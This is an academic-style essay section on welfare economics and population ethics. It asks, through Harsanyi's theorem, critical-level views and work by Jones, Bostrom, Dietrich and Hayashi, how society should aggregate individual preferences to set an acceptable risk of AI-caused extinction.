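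Chang proposes excluding objectionable preferences unless that would override a unanimous preference. But by Harsanyi's theorem, a society that obeys expected utility theory and honours every unanimous preference must rank all lotteries by a weighted sum of people's full utilities, even when people disagree. It can exclude a preference only if some choice of weights has the same effect, as in the case of malice. No weights can exclude the concern of the two people who want each other to live, because both have a cutoff of 6.9%, and so does every weighted sum of their full utilities.

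## Do future generations count if only living people's preferences are added?

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed list of people, each of whom can rank every possible outcome, but extinction changes who will ever live. Suppose that if humanity survives, a girl called Fay will be born in 2060. The Pareto condition gives no direct guidance about Fay, because she has no preferences today and never will if AI kills everyone first. It is also unclear whether extinction would be worse for her, because she would never exist.

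How society treats people like Fay greatly affects the risk it will accept. Suppose, as before, that everyone alive has a welfare of 1 without AI and 1.111 if AI goes well, and so a cutoff of 10%. Suppose also that if humanity survives, future people will have a total welfare of 10 for every living person, with or without AI. Adding this 10 to both survival outcomes gives 11 without AI and 11.111 with it, so society's cutoff falls to 1 − 11/11.111, or 1%. At a risk of 5%, society would refuse AI even though everyone alive wants it.

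The social cutoff falls so far because these future people have much to lose and nothing to gain. It is still a weighted average, with a weight of one-tenth on the living's cutoff of 10% and the rest on future people's cutoff of 0%. If AI raised future welfare from 10 to 11.11, the same proportional gain as for the living, the social cutoff would stay at 10%. If AI raised future welfare to 15, the social cutoff would be 32%.

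Society could leave Fay out, count her only as far as living people care about her, or add her welfare to the sum directly.

### Counting the unborn through the living

If living people care about Fay, their utilities already reflect her welfare, and the theorem needs no change. As with Carla and her parents, Fay's weight is the total concern that others feel for her. If each of eight billion people cared about Fay one eight-billionth as much as about themselves, she would count as much as a living person would in a society where everyone was selfish.

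| Total concern for each future person | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% |

If society adds only living people's preferences, it never overrules the living when they agree. The weakness is that future people then count only if the living care about them. If the living stopped caring, society would have no reason to leave future people a habitable planet. Society could also add future people's own welfare, but it would then count them twice, once directly and once through living people's concern for them.

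How much people care is hard to establish. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, one commenter argues that concern for distant generations is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest terms, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another commenter replies that almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily. Both could be right, since someone can strongly want humanity to continue without caring a trillion times as much about a trillion future people as about one. Even a total concern of 0.1 nearly halves the cutoff in the table.

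Concern for descendants also affects how much extinction risk people should accept for longer lives. To a selfish person, dying of cancer and dying in an extinction are equally bad. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the two risks separately, with varying degrees of concern between generations, and find that people can partly or fully hedge against their own death by having children, but cannot hedge against extinction this way. A parent who cares about descendants therefore loses more from extinction than from an ordinary death, and should accept less extinction risk than a selfish person would for the same cut in mortality.

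### Adding the unborn to the sum

To give Fay a place of her own, we have to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose everyone's welfare is on a common scale and everyone in a population has the same weight. For a population of n people with total welfare T, Harsanyi's theorem gives a social value of

aₙT + bₙ.

The theorem does not determine how aₙ and bₙ change with n. A society could set aₙ to 1 and add up welfare, or set it to 1/n and take the average. Either way it would satisfy Harsanyi's conditions within each population.

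The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson filled this gap with a critical level, c. This is the level of welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The added axiom is that c is the same however many other people there are and however well off they are. Adding one person at the critical level then leaves the social value unchanged:

aₙ₊₁(T + c) + bₙ₊₁ = aₙT + bₙ.

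This holds for every T, so aₙ₊₁ = aₙ and bₙ₊₁ = bₙ − aₙc. Each new person therefore adds their welfare minus c. Averaging violates the axiom because a new person leaves the average unchanged only if their welfare equals the average, which differs between populations.

Dean Spears and Stéphane Zuber derive a more general sum of this kind in *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2023). One of their axioms is that if two possible people will have different levels of welfare, the higher level should go to the one who is more likely to exist. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a future with ten people, including Fay, and a 40% chance of a future in which only Gus exists. By this axiom, the higher level should go to Fay. A society that averages welfare would give it to Gus, because a unit of welfare for Fay raises the expected average by only 0.06, compared with 0.4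 for Gus.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) take a third route in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. They start from a single ranking of the prospects a person might face, which can include a chance of never existing. Suppose only one of two possible people will exist, and it does not matter which. Tossing a coin to decide is then just as good, and it gives each of them half a chance of living and half a chance of never existing. Anonymity turns a question about how many people there should be into a question about which prospect is better for one person. If the ranking of prospects obeys expected utility and treats never existing as equivalent to a life at level c, the result is again the sum of each person's welfare minus c.

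McCarthy and colleagues' main theorem is more general. It does not require individuals or society to obey expected utility, and for variable populations it adds only a mild condition called Omega Independence. Roughly, this condition means that adding the same chance of never existing to two prospects does not change which is better. The theorem also allows for lives that cannot be compared with never existing.

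None of these results fixes the value of c, which strongly affects the acceptable risk. Suppose the future welfare of 10 belongs to ten people with a welfare of 1 each. The critical level for the living cancels out, because they will have existed whatever happens.

| Critical level | What future people add | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
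| 1.05 | −0.5 | 18.2% |

At a critical level of 1.1, survival without AI would be no better than extinction, and society would accept any risk short of certain death. A high critical level therefore treats the birth of people with good lives as a loss. A level of 0 avoids this but leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

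### Why caring more about the future can raise the cutoff

Jones found that giving more weight to the future can make society either much more cautious or much less. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, less discounting lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI also halves mortality. With mortality unchanged, the cutoff falls to zero as discounting disappears, because society would be risking an endless future for a finite gain.

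The difference comes from population growth. Suppose births and deaths both equal 1% of the population each year, so the population stays constant without AI. Jones's two cases then amount to discounting future welfare at 2% and 0.55% a year. If AI halves the death rate and the birth rate stays at 1%, the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. This growth offsets part of the discounting, so the effective rates fall to 1.5% and 0.05%.

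A constant stream of welfare is worth its yearly amount divided by the effective rate. Lowering the rate from 2% to 1.5% makes the future a third more valuable, while lowering it from 0.55% to 0.05% makes it eleven times as valuable. In the second case, the total is about 1,233 without AI and 14,000 with it, and 1 − 1,233/14,000 is 91.2%.

Jones argues that the constant birth rate is not essential. In a second example, the same number of people are born every year, there is no discounting, and AI doubles life expectancy. Total welfare then doubles, so society would accept a risk of up to 50%. This shows that large cutoffs do not require endless population growth, but 50% is still far below 91%. The table separates the effects by keeping the discount rate at 0.55% and changing only who counts and how many people are born:

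| Whose welfare counts | Same mortality | Halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 6.2% | 36.5% |
| Everyone, with a fixed number of births each year | 3.1% | 34.3% |
| Everyone, with births rising in step with the population | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If the number of births is fixed, counting future generations hardly changes the cutoff for halved mortality, because they gain from longer lives in nearly the same proportion as the living do. Nearly all of the rise to 91.2% comes from people who would never have existed without AI. A summary of Jones's work written for the effective altruism community attributes this effect to total utilitarianism, in which each additional person adds as much as the last. A positive critical level would make this effect smaller.

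The same summary describes a version of the model that separates society's concern for later generations from people's concern for their own later years. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a life a third more valuable. This gain is the same for every generation, so if the number of births doesn't change and any gain in consumption is ignored, the cutoff is 25% however much society cares about the distant future.

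Counting additional people at full value can lead to extreme gambles. In Jones's model with a yearly risk, population growth of 0.5% a year while AI is running would cancel half of a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If growth matched or exceeded the risk, it would never be best to stop running AI. Similarly, a total utilitarian would accept a bet with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare, and would accept it again after each win. Humanity's chance of surviving ten such bets would be less than one in a thousand.

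### The case for counting only existing people

One reason to leave Fay out is that nobody suffers if she never exists. In the 1970s the philosopher Jan Narveson argued similarly that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills the living, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

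Neutrality is hard to combine with Harsanyi's axioms, as Broome has argued. Suppose creating Fay with a welfare of 1 is neither better nor worse than not creating her, and the same is true of creating her with a welfare of 2. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then by transitivity the two outcomes in which she exists are equally good. But the Pareto condition implies that the one in which she has 2 is better. Someone who wants to remain neutral can reply that creating her and not creating her are not comparable. This gives up completeness, and may leave society unable to rank a risk of extinction against a gain for the living.

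Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people, and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work. He compares launching AI now with never launching it, and also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, each year of research cuts that risk by a tenth, and 2.5% of living people die each year during the wait. Society would then maximise living people's life expectancy by waiting only about eight months, when the risk would still be 19%.

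Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer, because humanity does not age. If all other causes of extinction carried a combined risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait in the same model would be 29 years, with a 0.9% risk at launch. A commenter on Bostrom's paper worked out a compromise in which living people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They would wait 11 years, launch at a risk of about 6%, and still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Bostrom's short wait therefore depends heavily on giving future people no weight.

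Bostrom expects people's concern for others to be "roughly a wash", because a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This may be true of concern among the living, but not of concern for the unborn. A grandmother can care about great-grandchildren who do not exist yet, and they have no preferences that could offset hers. Häggström objects that his own concern for future generations falls outside Bostrom's analysis. This omission is serious for Harsanyi's theorem even if only existing people count, because the theorem adds up all their preferences, including those about other people.

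In the discussion, Bostrom answers that he is not proposing the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He adds that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they are neutral among all possible future people. This description seems right, but it does not show that future people should have no weight. A government that gave them none would have no reason to store nuclear waste safely beyond the lifetimes of people now alive.

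Another commenter objects that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have risked extinction for a slim chance of immortality. By Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, a 3% chance of success would have been enough to justify the risk. If an earlier generation had taken that gamble and lost, nobody alive today would exist. Someone strictly neutral about creating people has to say that this would have been no loss beyond the deaths of the people then alive.

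### Does safety spending depend on the unborn?

Jones suggests that society may not need to settle these questions before it spends money on reducing the risk. His model of safety spending can include future generations by replacing V, the value of a living person's remaining life, with V + W_F, where W_F is the value society gives to the welfare of later people. The baseline sets W_F to zero, and Jones concludes that even a selfish population should spend heavily. In one variation, he adds future people equal in number to today's population and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The best level of spending then rises from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%, and the average across the 10 million runs with random inputs rises from 8.1% to 18.4%.

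These figures contain the same mismatch of units as the baseline. In consistent units, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk does depend on the unborn. It is zero if only the living count, about 5% of GDP a year with Jones's modest allowance for future people, and about 27% with ten times as many future people. Jones's argument holds when the risk is higher. At 5%, the danger to living people justifies heavy spending even if Fay counts for nothing.

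## Does a person's attitude to risk show how much they stand to gain or lose?

The sums for parents, children and future people used vNM utility as a measure of welfare. But vNM utilities only represent how a person chooses between lotteries. From Carla's choices alone, we can't tell whether her cutoff of 1.9% means that AI would improve her life very little, or that it would improve her life a great deal but she dislikes gambling with her welfare.

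The difference matters to a utilitarian, who adds up well-being. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each have a well-being of 0 in extinction, 65 without AI and 100 if AI goes well, and that Ben and Carla dislike risks in well-being. Going ahead with AI then raises expected total well-being if the extinction risk is below 35%. Now suppose each person's well-being without AI is instead 98.1, and that Ana and Ben like such risks to different degrees. The limit falls to 1.9%, even though each person ranks every lottery over these outcomes the same way in both cases.

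### The Sen–Weymark critique

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism, because it adds up vNM utilities rather than the well-being that utilitarianism adds up, and the axioms do not imply that the two are the same. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument.

Suppose Hana and Ivo have the same well-being in every outcome. Hana is neutral about risks in well-being, so she would exchange a coin toss between 0 and 100 for a sure 50. Ivo is averse to such risks and would settle for a sure 28.

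| | Extinction | Life without AI | AI that goes well | Individual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of each | 0 | 90 | 100 | |
| Hana's vNM utility | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Ivo's vNM utility | 0 | 96.5 | 100 | 3.5% |

AI would give Hana and Ivo 10 more units of well-being each. If their utilities are weighted equally, Hana's gain adds 10 to the social sum and Ivo's adds 3.5. Society would then accept a catastrophe risk of up to 6.7%, while a utilitarian who maximised expected total well-being would accept up to 10%.

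No choice of weights can make the two people equal in both gains and losses. If society multiplies Ivo's utility by 2.9, their gains count equally, but the loss of his present life then counts as 279 and the loss of hers as 90. So this problem is separate from the question of which weights to use.

*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) explains Weymark's further objection that the sum is only one way to write down the social ranking. Ranking outcomes by U₁ + U₂ gives the same order as ranking them by e^U₁ × e^U₂. If those exponentials measured well-being, a society that obeyed Harsanyi's axioms would be multiplying people's well-being rather than adding it.

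The critique leaves Harsanyi's proof intact and challenges only the claim that its result is utilitarian.

### Does well-being have any other measure?

Harsanyi thought Sen's distinction was pointless. He replied that if society uses a person's vNM utility to represent that person's interests, refusing to call it a measure of welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". He treated risk aversion as a by-product of diminishing returns. Carla turns down gambles over money because each extra dollar does less for her than the last. On this view, people have no separate attitude to risk in well-being itself.

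Sen answered with an imagined conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers can mean if they are not vNM utilities. The other replies that they reflect introspection about how well off people are and how large the gaps are. Many people think they can make such judgments, but it is less clear that Ivo can tell by introspection whether AI would improve his life by 10 units or by 3.5.

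Broome reaches a conclusion close to Harsanyi's for a different reason. He argues that we have a fair grasp of which of two lives is better, but utilitarianism also depends on how much better, and he doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of that. We can get one from preferences between lotteries. Saying that life without AI is 96.5% of the way from extinction to the good AI future would then just mean that it is as good for Ivo as a 96.5% chance of that future.

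Greaves (2017) gives the fullest defence along these lines in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose one cubic parcel is twice as big as another. It needs a doorway twice as wide if "twice as big" means twice the width, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage settles which parcel is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word one of the exact meanings it could have, rather than confusing vNM utility with some other quantity. He then proved that utilitarianism in that sense follows from his axioms.

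This defence would be weaker if there were an obvious rival measure. Greaves considers three that do not depend on vNM utility:

- Count the distinct levels of happiness that lie between two states. This works only if happiness comes in a finite number of steps.
- Measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Nobody yet knows whether a suitable quantity exists.
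- Add up the contributions of separate parts of life, such as health and education. This requires each part to contribute independently of the others, which seems unlikely.

Greaves calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". That seems right about whether Harsanyi made a mistake, but it leaves open which quantity society should care about. If neuroscientists found a good measure of happiness, and Hana and Ivo gained equally on it, "well-being" could mean happiness as properly as vNM utility. Society would still have to make a moral choice between a cutoff of 10% and one of 6.7%.

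If Harsanyi and Broome are right, a cautious person's cutoff feeds directly into the social cutoff. Ivo's 3.5% then shows that he has little to gain compared with what he could lose, and society should average it with Hana's 10% using the formula for the social cutoff.

### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without defining well-being as vNM utility. They imagine an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, as the nineteenth-century utilitarians did, and they ask what happens if this ranking also has to cover lotteries. They make six assumptions:

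- A continuous path leads from any sure outcome to any other.
- Each person has continuous preferences between lotteries that obey the expected-utility axioms.
- Each person's well-being varies continuously from one outcome to the next.
- People's levels of well-being can vary independently of one another, at least over some range.
- Between sure outcomes, each person prefers the one that gives them more well-being.
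- There is a way to extend the observer's ranking to lotteries that obeys the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, called Assumption H. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of vNM utilities. On sure outcomes, it must also follow total well-being. If one unit of well-being moves from one person to another, total well-being stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must too. The first person's loss of weighted utility must therefore equal the second person's gain, whatever levels they start from. This is possible only if each unit of well-being adds the same amount to a person's vNM utility at every level, so vNM utility must be a straight-line function of well-being.

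Once that is established, any society that satisfies Harsanyi's axioms must add up people's well-being, even if it had no prior commitment to utilitarianism. It may still give some people's well-being more weight than others', so Fleurbaey and Mongin call the result weighted utilitarianism.

Ivo does not fit these assumptions. If he starts at 90, moving 10 units from Hana to him leaves the weighted sum unchanged only if his weight is 2.9 times hers. If he starts at 80, his weight must be 2.4 times hers. No single ratio works at both levels, so Assumption H is false in any society that includes both Hana and Ivo. In effect, the assumption rules out people who are averse to risks in well-being.

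Fleurbaey and Mongin see only two ways to resist their argument. One is to say that Assumption H has no bearing on utilitarianism, which they think Harsanyi could not consistently do. The other is to reject the expected-utility axioms or the Pareto principle for society. They have shown that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's axioms must treat vNM utility as a measure of well-being, but not that people are neutral about risks in well-being. If people like Ivo exist, then by the same proof a utilitarian about well-being has to give up one of the axioms.

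### Giving society the average attitude to risk

In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026), the economist Franz Dietrich accepts that consequence. He holds that a person's vNM utility mixes their well-being with their attitude to risk in well-being, and he tries to separate the two using only the person's preferences.

Dietrich assumes that each person's attitude to risk is constant. If a gamble improves by the same amount of well-being in every outcome, the sure well-being that is equally good must improve by that amount too. Someone who finds an even chance of 1 or 2 as good as a sure 1.4 must find an even chance of 2 or 3 as good as a sure 2.4. It follows that utility U depends on well-being W according to

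U = (e^(ρW) − 1)/ρ,

where ρ (rho) is the attitude to risk in well-being. It is negative for someone averse to such risks and positive for someone who likes them. If ρ is 0, U equals W. Hana has a ρ of 0, and Ivo's utilities in the table come from a ρ of −0.02, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

To find ρ from a person's choices, Dietrich also assumes that situations can have any level of well-being, however high or low. A person whose utility has a ceiling must then be averse to risks in well-being, because well-being has no ceiling. For utility functions with a constant γ, well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, whatever the value of γ. Each doubling of wealth would therefore add as much to Carla's well-being as to Ana's. The ceiling on utility that keeps Carla's cutoff so low in Jones's model would come entirely from her attitude to risk, not from any limit on how much wealth can improve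 her life.

The assumption about situations of every level nearly builds in this answer. If Carla's well-being does have a ceiling, she could be neutral about risks in well-being, and her vNM utility would measure her well-being correctly. Dietrich accepts that other assumptions would give other measures. To compare people, he assigns everyone the same well-being at a reference point, such as the poverty line, and the same benefit from a small improvement there.

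Suppose well-being is measured separately and everyone has Ivo's attitude to risk. A gain of 10 units then adds four times as much to Harsanyi's sum for someone at 10 as for someone at 80. Philosophers use the term prioritarianism for a view that gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi, a committed utilitarian, was in effect a prioritarian.

Dietrich compares several ways for a utilitarian to deal with risk. One is to maximise expected total well-being, which obeys expected utility but can override a unanimous preference. If everyone were like Ivo and rejected any risk above 3.5%, society would still accept a 10% risk under this rule. Another is to add up the sure well-being that each person considers as good as their gamble. This respects unanimity, but society's ranking no longer obeys expected utility.

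His own proposal, risk-impartial utilitarianism, ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. It ranks lotteries by applying people's average ρ to that total, so society shares its members' typical attitude to risk instead of being risk-neutral. Like expected total well-being, this rule obeys expected utility but not the Pareto principle.

Oddly, the rule can make society refuse an extinction risk that every member would accept. Hana and Ivo have an average ρ of −0.01, and their total well-being is 180 without AI and 200 if AI goes well. The social cutoff is then 3.5%, the same as Ivo's own, even though Hana tolerates more risk. With two people like Hana and two like Ivo, the cutoff falls to 0.9%, so at a 2% risk society would refuse AI even though all four people want it. With ten of each, the cutoff is about 1 in 76 million. It falls because a catastrophe that strikes everyone puts more total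 well-being at stake as the population grows, while the average ρ stays the same.

Applying the average attitude to average well-being would avoid this. The table compares the rules, with the AI future counting as 100 for each person in the first row:

| Rule | Hana and Ivo | Two people like Ivo |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of vNM utilities | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Expected total well-being | 10% | 10% |
| Sum of equally good sure amounts | 5.3% | 3.5% |
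| Total well-being, average attitude | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Average well-being, average attitude | 6.1% | 3.5% |

In the last two rows, society first counts Ivo's gains and losses in well-being exactly as it counts Hana's. His caution then affects the social cutoff only through the average attitude to risk. The last rule seems the more reasonable of the two for extinction, but it can still conflict with unanimous preferences when people's fates differ.

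### Giving priority according to attitude to risk

One can also keep Harsanyi's sum and accept that it does not add up well-being. Dietrich notes that the philosopher Pietro Cibinel defends a version of this called the risk-priority view. On this view, society adjusts each person's well-being according to that person's own attitude to risk and then adds up the results, whereas ordinary prioritarianism makes the same adjustment for everyone.

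This means giving up a principle called Outcome Anonymity, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Suppose there is no risk and only one person can receive the benefits of AI. If Hana gets them, she has a well-being of 100 and Ivo has 90, and with equal weights on the utilities in the first table the sum is 196.5. If Ivo gets them, the two levels are swapped and the sum is 190. Society therefore prefers to help Hana, and would still prefer to do so if helping Ivo also raised Hana from 90 to 96.

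The view replaces Outcome Anonymity with an axiom called Interprofile Anonymity. If society prefers to help Hana when she is risk-neutral and Ivo is risk-averse, it must prefer to help Ivo when the two swap attitudes. More generally, if people swap both their prospects and their attitudes to risk, society must rank the swapped prospects as it ranked the originals. The attitudes of people the choice does not affect make no difference. Together with strong Pareto, the axiom implies that everyone with the same attitude to risk has the same utility function in the sum, with the same weight. Society may favour some attitudes over others in a given situation, but it may not favour a person because of who they are.

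One argument that attitudes to risk matter even when no risk remains starts from what people would choose before knowing how well off they will be. Suppose Ivo dislikes risks in well-being and Jun likes them, and they are equally likely to end up both badly off or both well off. In either case, society can raise the well-being of one of them by the same fixed amount. It could toss a coin to decide whom to help, or it could plan to help Ivo if they are badly off and Jun if they are well off. The plan gives each of them the same expected well-being as the coin toss, but it makes Ivo's prospects safer and Jun's riskier, so both prefer it. If they turn out to be badly off, society can justify helping Ivo on the grounds that Jun would have chosen this plan.

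Jun might answer that nobody asked for consent, and that the good times in which the plan would have helped never came. The argument also relies on what everyone would prefer in advance, so it will persuade only people who already accept the ex ante Pareto principle.

A second argument is based on responsibility. Suppose a storm gives anyone who stays at home a 50% chance of being struck by lightning, and anyone who goes surfing a 75% chance. Jun surfs, Ivo stays at home, and lightning strikes both. If there is first aid for only one of them, it seems right to help Ivo, who took less risk. The next step is to treat a general attitude to risk as a similar choice, for which people are partly responsible even when their misfortune is unrelated to anything they did. This step is harder to accept, because people may not choose how cautious they are.

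Interprofile Anonymity does not determine how much weight each attitude should have. One suggestion is to choose a moderately low level of well-being at which one more unit counts equally for risk-averse and risk-neutral people. A unit then counts for more below that level if the person is risk averse, and for less above it. If the level is 20, Ivo's loss of his present life counts as 62 and Hana's as 90, and the social cutoff is 7.4%. If the level is 50, Ivo's loss counts as 113 and the cutoff is 6.5%. On the risk-priority view, Ivo's cutoff therefore enters the weighted average as it does for Harsanyi, but its weight depends on a moral judgment about how bad a life must be before a cautious person's losses should count for more than anyone else's.

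## Does a more cautious population make a more cautious society?

If everyone in a society that meets Harsanyi's conditions becomes less willing to gamble, the society may accept more risk of AI catastrophe rather than less.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all become more cautious, and their individual cutoffs fall from 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% to 30%, 4% and 1.5%. If each keeps a one-third share in the average, the social cutoff falls from 13.9% to 11.8%. But if Ana's share rises to 60% and the others' shares fall to 20% each, the social cutoff rises to 19.1%. The theorem allows this shift in shares but does not require it, because the theorem does not link the weights before and after a change in preferences.

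Using the same rule to set the weights both times does not always prevent a rise. In Jones's model, the new cutoffs correspond to a γ of about 1.055 for Ana, 2.17 for Ben and 3.3 for Carla. The table shows the social cutoff under five ways of comparing people:

| What counts equally for everyone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI that goes well, compared with extinction | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| Life without AI, compared with extinction | 16.9% | 13.9% |
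| AI that goes well, compared with life without AI | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| An extra dollar today | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Immediate infinite consumption, compared with extinction | 4.9% | 7.4% |

The last row shows relative utilitarianism when the alternatives include infinite consumption. When Ana becomes more cautious, the value to her of AI with 10% growth rises from 0.10 to 0.41 of the value of infinite consumption. Her share in the average rises from 5% to 17%, and her cutoff is still much higher than the others'.

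### Hayashi's theorem

In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, the economist Takashi Hayashi (2020) asks whether any rule for combining people's preferences could rule out such reversals. Hayashi considers an economy in which a social outcome is a list of what each person consumes. Each person cares only about their own consumption, prefers more to less, and does not like risk for its own sake. Individuals and society obey expected utility theory.

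Risk aversion is hard to define for a society because its outcomes are lists of incomes, which can't be ordered by size the way a gambler's winnings can. Hayashi therefore uses a definition that compares only choices. One set of preferences is more risk averse than another if it ranks a sure outcome above a lottery whenever the other does. A sure outcome is itself a lottery with one possible result, so two sets of preferences can be compared in this way only if they rank all sure outcomes alike. The more risk-averse utility function is then a concave transformation of the other, as √x is of x.

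Hayashi then requires the rule to satisfy weak ex ante Pareto and to make society more risk averse whenever everyone becomes more risk averse. Together, these requirements imply that society's ranking of lotteries always matches one particular person's, as long as people's rankings of sure consumption stay the same. If money is the only good, those rankings never change because everyone prefers more, so society always follows the same person's ranking of lotteries, whatever the others' attitudes to risk. If strong Pareto, which gives everyone a positive weight, replaces weak Pareto, no rule meets both requirements.

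The proof has four steps:

1. Take two situations in which people rank sure consumption the same way but have different attitudes to risk. There is always a third situation, with the same rankings of sure consumption, in which nobody is more risk averse than in either of the other two.
2. By the requirement on risk aversion, society in the third situation is no more risk averse than in the other two. Preferences that can be compared for risk aversion agree about sure outcomes, so society ranks sure outcomes the same way in all three situations. This ranking therefore cannot depend on people's attitudes to risk.
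3. By Harsanyi's theorem, society adds up weighted utilities. If two people have positive weights, the amount of one person's consumption that society would give up to increase the other's depends on how their utilities curve. A change in their attitudes to risk changes the curves, and with them society's ranking of some sure outcomes. This contradicts step 2.
4. Only one person can therefore have a positive weight. It must be the same person in every such situation, or society's ranking of sure outcomes would change when the weight moved to someone else.

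### How caution becomes aversion to inequality

Hayashi illustrates the conflict with two people, here called Kira and Leo, who have equal weights. At first both are risk neutral about consumption, so each has a utility of x from consuming x. Society ranks outcomes by their total consumption, regardless of who gets it. Then both become risk averse, and their utility changes to x^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

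Suppose ρ is ½, so society now adds up square roots. It can either give Kira 81 and Leo 1 for certain, or give them 36 each. The risk-neutral society prefers the unequal outcome, because the total is 82 rather than 72. The risk-averse society prefers the equal one, because the square roots add up to 12 rather than 10. Now add a chance that the equal option fails and leaves both with nothing. The risk-neutral society refuses this gamble at any probability of failure. The risk-averse society accepts it if the probability is below one in six. Everyone has become more cautious, yet society takes a gamble it would have refused, because it has also become more averse to inequality.

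The same thing can happen when both people gain from AI. Let extinction leave each of them with nothing:

| | Without AI | AI that goes well | Cutoff with utility x | Cutoff with utility √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 400 | 441 | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Leo | 4 | 64 | 93.8% | 75% |
| Society | | | 20% | 24.1% |

Both individual cutoffs fall, but the social cutoff rises, even though the welfare weights stay at 1. Taking square roots shrinks Kira's large numbers more than Leo's small ones, so Leo's share in the average rises from 13% to 28%. This raises the social cutoff because Leo has far more to gain from AI.

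Other weights would avoid the reversal here. If AI that goes well counted as 1 for each of them, the social cutoff would fall from 51.5% to 39.9%. But Hayashi's theorem shows that a rule must give one person all the weight to avoid reversals in every choice.

*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) illustrates the link between risk and inequality with a medical example. Two patients are moderately ill. One treatment would cure one of them and leave the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured. Another would certainly give both a partial recovery. If both patients like risk, they prefer the first treatment, so by the Pareto condition society does too. The two possible results of that treatment differ only in which patient is cured, so society can prefer it only if it ranks one cured patient and one ill patient above two who have partly recovered. If both patients are cautious,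 society must rank them the other way, even though the health outcomes are the same.

### Where the expectation holds

Collective risk aversion still makes sense for a narrower set of choices. If the only possible outcomes are extinction, life without AI and AI that goes well, and everyone ranks them in that order from worst to best, a society that gives everyone equal weight in the average always becomes more cautious when its members do. Hayashi's result does not apply here because one person's gains cannot vary separately from another's, but it does apply when AI policies differ in who benefits.

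Economists have also studied a society's attitude to risks in its total resources, assuming it always shares them out in the best way. Even then, a group does not always become more risk averse when its members do. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, found conditions under which it does. They set the welfare weights so that an extra dollar has the same social value for everyone at the poverty line. If nobody likes risk, transfers from people above the line to people below it then always make society better off.

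For one common family of utility functions, they proved that replacing a member of such a society with a more risk-averse one makes the society more cautious when average resources are near the poverty line. The result also holds further below the line if both the old and the new member are more risk averse than everyone else, and further above it if both are less risk averse than everyone else.

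With the line for Ana, Ben and Carla at today's average consumption, this rule gives the fourth row of the first table, where the social cutoff falls from 17.6% to 14.5%. With the line at half that level, the cutoff falls from 25.1% to 21.7%. Society becomes more cautious in both cases, but the choice of line affects the cutoff more than the change in people's attitudes does. An extra dollar at low incomes is worth much more to Ben and Carla than to Ana, so lowering the line reduces their weights relative to hers.

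### The puzzle of comparing people

Step 2 of Hayashi's proof leads to a principle that many people would accept for its own sake: when nothing is uncertain, attitudes to risk should not matter. Economists often compare people's incomes or health without asking how they would gamble. In another paper, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that this practice conflicts with two other principles, even when society is judging only how well off one person is. The three principles are:

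- **Statewise dominance.** If one person's situation turns out at least as good as another's however the uncertainty is resolved, it is at least as good beforehand.
- **Respect for preferences.** If a person prefers one prospect to another, it is better for that person.
- **Irrelevance of risk attitudes without risk.** Two people with the same sure outcome, who rank all sure outcomes alike, are equally well off, even if one is more cautious.

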